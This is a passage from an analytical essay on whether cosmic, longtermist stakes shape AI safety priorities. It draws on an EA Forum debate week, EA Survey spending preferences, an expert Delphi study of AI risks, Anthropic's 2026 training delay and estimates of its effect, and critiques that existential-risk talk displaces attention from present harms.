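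The ranking of alignment work against the pause is the least stable. On expected value, alignment work would tie with the pause if the best guess for its effect were one point instead of half a point, a small change given ranges this wide. On the person-affecting view, the pause does more good than harm if it cuts the risk of takeover by more than about 1.3 points, and at three points it would move from last place to first.

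## How have cosmic stakes shaped priorities in practice?

Most people who make decisions about AI never work out how a project would affect distant galaxies. Many who do are part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In 2025 its main discussion site, the EA Forum, asked users to choose between preventing extinction and improving the future.

### A vote on extinction

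The forum held Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March. It asked users whether the next available person or donor would do more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" or by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". In *Announcing*, the post introducing the event, the organisers invited users to place their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and attach a comment. The voters were therefore a self-selected group within an unusual community.

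Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "our" in the debate statement as intelligent life originating on Earth, so a machine civilisation that had killed every human would still count as survival. MacAskill pointed out in *Existential Choices Debate Week* that, on this definition, most alignment work counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement for roughly this reason, although he thinks AI risk deserves the most attention. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted in favour, though he and Cotton-Barratt may well want the same work done.

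Tremlett suggested counting an AI civilisation as survival only if its minds had moral value. Cotton-Barratt objected that people might then never agree on what counted as extinction, because they would have to decide what a misaligned future was worth before they could vote.

The voters also disagreed about how likely extinction was. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at about 1%, while another thought extinction within five years was more likely than not unless people acted. The organisers published the final spread of votes as a picture in *Best of*, but readers can infer little about a voter's priorities from their position on the line without also knowing their definition and their estimate of the risk.

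Several commenters who favoured preventing extinction claimed only that they could do more about it, not that it mattered more. One of them, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond preventing extinction, because visions he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that everybody has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user replied that environmentalists, libertarians and the left all think about this already.

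One participant thought the forum shouldn't have held the week. He argued that few projects clearly serve one aim and not the other, and that a public debate about weighing extinction against other losses would look out of touch to more than 95% of people trying to do good.

### How would the movement spend its money?

Respondents to the effective altruism movement's *EA Survey* would give 29.7% of resources to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks, 18.7% to farm animals, 16.0% to other existential risks, 5.1% to wild animals and 7.3% to everything else. These figures show respondents' preferences rather than what funders spend.

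The categories don't separate preventing catastrophe from improving the futures that avoid it, and s-risks have no category of their own. Large funders also tend to group their grants by field, such as AI or biosecurity. The definition that confused the debate week therefore matters here too. Preventing catastrophe gets 39.2% of the preferred budget if it includes all AI work, but at most 16.0% if AI work counts as improving the future. A grant for alignment research could reasonably count as either, so spending by field can't show whether donors have accepted the argument for Flourishing.

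The survey links spending preferences to beliefs. Concern for the long-term future, willingness to back projects with a small chance of a large impact, risk neutrality and concern for digital minds tended to go together, and they predicted support for long-term causes quite well. But the causation could run either way. Some people may worry about AI because they care about the far future, while others may have come across arguments about the far future after they began to worry.

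### What 272 experts rated

A much larger group of specialists ranked the risks of AI without considering the cosmic endowment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 experts considered 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, they estimated the likelihood by 2030 of each level of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

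Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments carried on as they were. The table shows some of the average estimates for this scenario and for one with cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | With pragmatic precautions |
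|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These ratings hardly reflect long-run value. The forecasts stop in 2030, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, none of which covers people who might live later. The one exception is "authoritarian lock-in", which appears in the top level of the severity scale as an example of harm to society. It gets the same score as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

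The scale also treats all catastrophes above its threshold alike. A 20% chance of a million deaths and a 20% chance of human extinction would both be recorded as 20% in the top level. But the first means 200,000 expected deaths and the second means 1.6 billion, which is 8,000 times as many even without counting future people. The threshold strongly affects the probability estimates too. Forecasting tournaments that set it at roughly 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

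The study had trouble assessing risks to digital minds, which dominate many estimates of the future's value. It asked the experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but told them to adapt the scale for human and civil rights. Several said their answers reflected confusion about the question.

Even so, the experts' ratings support strong precautions. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. A regulator could act on that risk without taking a view about the far future.

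### Which stakes do public arguments name?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its main stake in the title. Readers can see why their own deaths would be bad without a theory of future generations. Soares has argued for the cosmic stakes elsewhere, so the book's focus on these deaths is deliberate.

A survey at a Harvard event about the book combined the two kinds of stake in one question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people, before and after a talk and discussion, how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Someone who expected AIs to kill everyone could give the same answer as someone who expected them to keep humans in comfort but take the galaxies. The audience had also chosen to attend, and one of the researchers had co-written the book.

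Company leaders more often name benefits that people now alive could enjoy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he avoided a "sci-fi" tone, with its uploaded minds and space exploration, partly because it leads people to take the claims less seriously. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes Amodei's January 2026 essay as a warning about AI's imminent risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) opened with medicine, science, poverty and the quality of human life.

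The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds these openings frustrating. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because the benefits justify the risk only if the risk can be made small.

### Does AI safety need the long term?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) that longtermism rarely makes a practical difference. If misaligned AI could kill everyone within a few decades, people have ample reason to prevent it for their own sake, and he thought campaigners would do better to start with that argument. Thornley and Shulman give governments similar advice in their case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as summarised by van der Merwe and Stafforini in *Future Matters Reader*.

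Whether Alexander is right depends on who is paying and how much the money improves safety. The illustration below uses Tarsney's three estimates of how much $1 million might raise humanity's chance of survival, and includes only the eight billion people alive today.

| Extra chance of survival from $1 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 800 | $1,250 |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 | About $156,000 |
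| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00016 | About $6 billion |

By Tarsney's figures, vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. A donor who believes the top row should therefore fund AI safety over vitamins, even without considering the far future. A donor who believes the middle row should fund vitamins, but the American government, which values preventing a death at about $10 million, should still fund the safety work. If the bottom row is right, neither should fund safety work unless they count future people.

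Governments need long-term arguments much less than charitable donors do. These arguments also matter more for some choices within AI safety than for the decision to work on it. On the person-affecting view, most work on Flourishing is nonessential.

### Decisions on pace in 2026

The clearest recent test of what influences a laboratory's decisions came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he presented the essay as a sequel to one from September that had called for slower development.

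Amodei gives practical reasons for delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He says no incident prompted the decision.

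Amodei gives his broader case in the essay's introduction. He thinks developers can make the risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model, very small by making the right choices. He considers stopping entirely neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. None of these reasons involves the cosmic endowment. The introduction uses the word "cosmic" only where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice".

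The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

Waiting periods would do more. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. The group estimates that keeping this up while AI rapidly improves would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. That would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, generously assuming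 that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

Lifland wants much more than this. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

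A rough calculation suggests that cosmic stakes matter more to the case for a long delay than for a short one. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die. At 170,000 deaths a day, 425,000 people, or about 0.005% of everyone alive, would die during a delay of two and a half days. Even someone who cares only about existing people should accept that delay if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.005 percentage points. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year slowdown, so the same person should accept it only if it cuts the risk by nearly eight points. On the impersonal view, almost any reduction in risk would justify the ten-year slowdown, because only one part in 500 million of what could be reached would be lost as galaxies recede.

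Amodei's delay can therefore be justified without appealing to cosmic stakes. A ten-year slowdown would need that appeal only if it reduced the risk by less than about eight percentage points, and people who think takeover is likely may expect a larger reduction. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is and whether China would cooperate.

### Has the far future crowded out the present?

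AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, and writers at the Brookings Institution have objected that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Legislators have limited time, and theories of superintelligence don't help someone who loses a welfare payment because of a faulty algorithm.

The most direct evidence on public opinion goes against the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about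 catastrophe.

But critics also worry about money, research careers and officials' time, and reading a headline uses none of these. Within effective altruism, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes that have risen in priority since 2022, according to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, while climate change and mental health fell to their lowest ratings on record in 2024. This looks like displacement, though the causes that lost ground aren't harms from AI, and the rapid progress of AI could explain much of the change without the cosmic argument. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents still wanted every cause to receive significant resources.

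Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more fundamental criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they say has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia lets companies present a dangerous project as a service to humanity. They want engineers to build systems that have defined purposes and can be properly tested. The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, and many people who fear an AI takeover reject eugenics and oppose the race to build AGI. But the recommendation about testing doesn't depend on that history, and plenty of alignment researchers would agree with it.

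There is some evidence that warnings about AI helped to start the race to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to found OpenAI. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension in his own strategy, since a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the field. Bostrom's original arithmetic argues against rushing, because even a very long delay would lose relatively little. It favours speed only if a developer also believes that a less careful rival will otherwise get there first, and almost every developer can believe that about the others.

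Vast stakes might also seem to excuse extreme acts. A fanatic who multiplied tiny probabilities by cosmic numbers could justify almost anything. In the *Discussion Thread*, John Salter wrote that he expected the far future to be bad on average, and Greg Colbourn asked why he didn't work to increase the risk of extinction. Salter replied that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. His answer is reassuring, but his restraint comes from the rules rather than from expected value. Another participant worried about a milder version, in which utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe for their own aims and leave everyone else with 5% less. He feared that other communities would start to think the same way.

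The last common objection is that all of this is speculation. In the same thread, Nick Laing doubted that anyone could steer politics or technology even 20 years ahead, and asked for an example of future-oriented work from 20 years ago that still mattered. Alignment research is a plausible example. In 2004, Yudkowsky was asking what goals a superintelligence should have, though no machine was close to being one. In 2026, a leading company delayed a training run partly to improve its model's alignment. Gebru and Torres could cite the same history as an example of harmful speculation, since it inspired some of the people who went on to build advanced AI.
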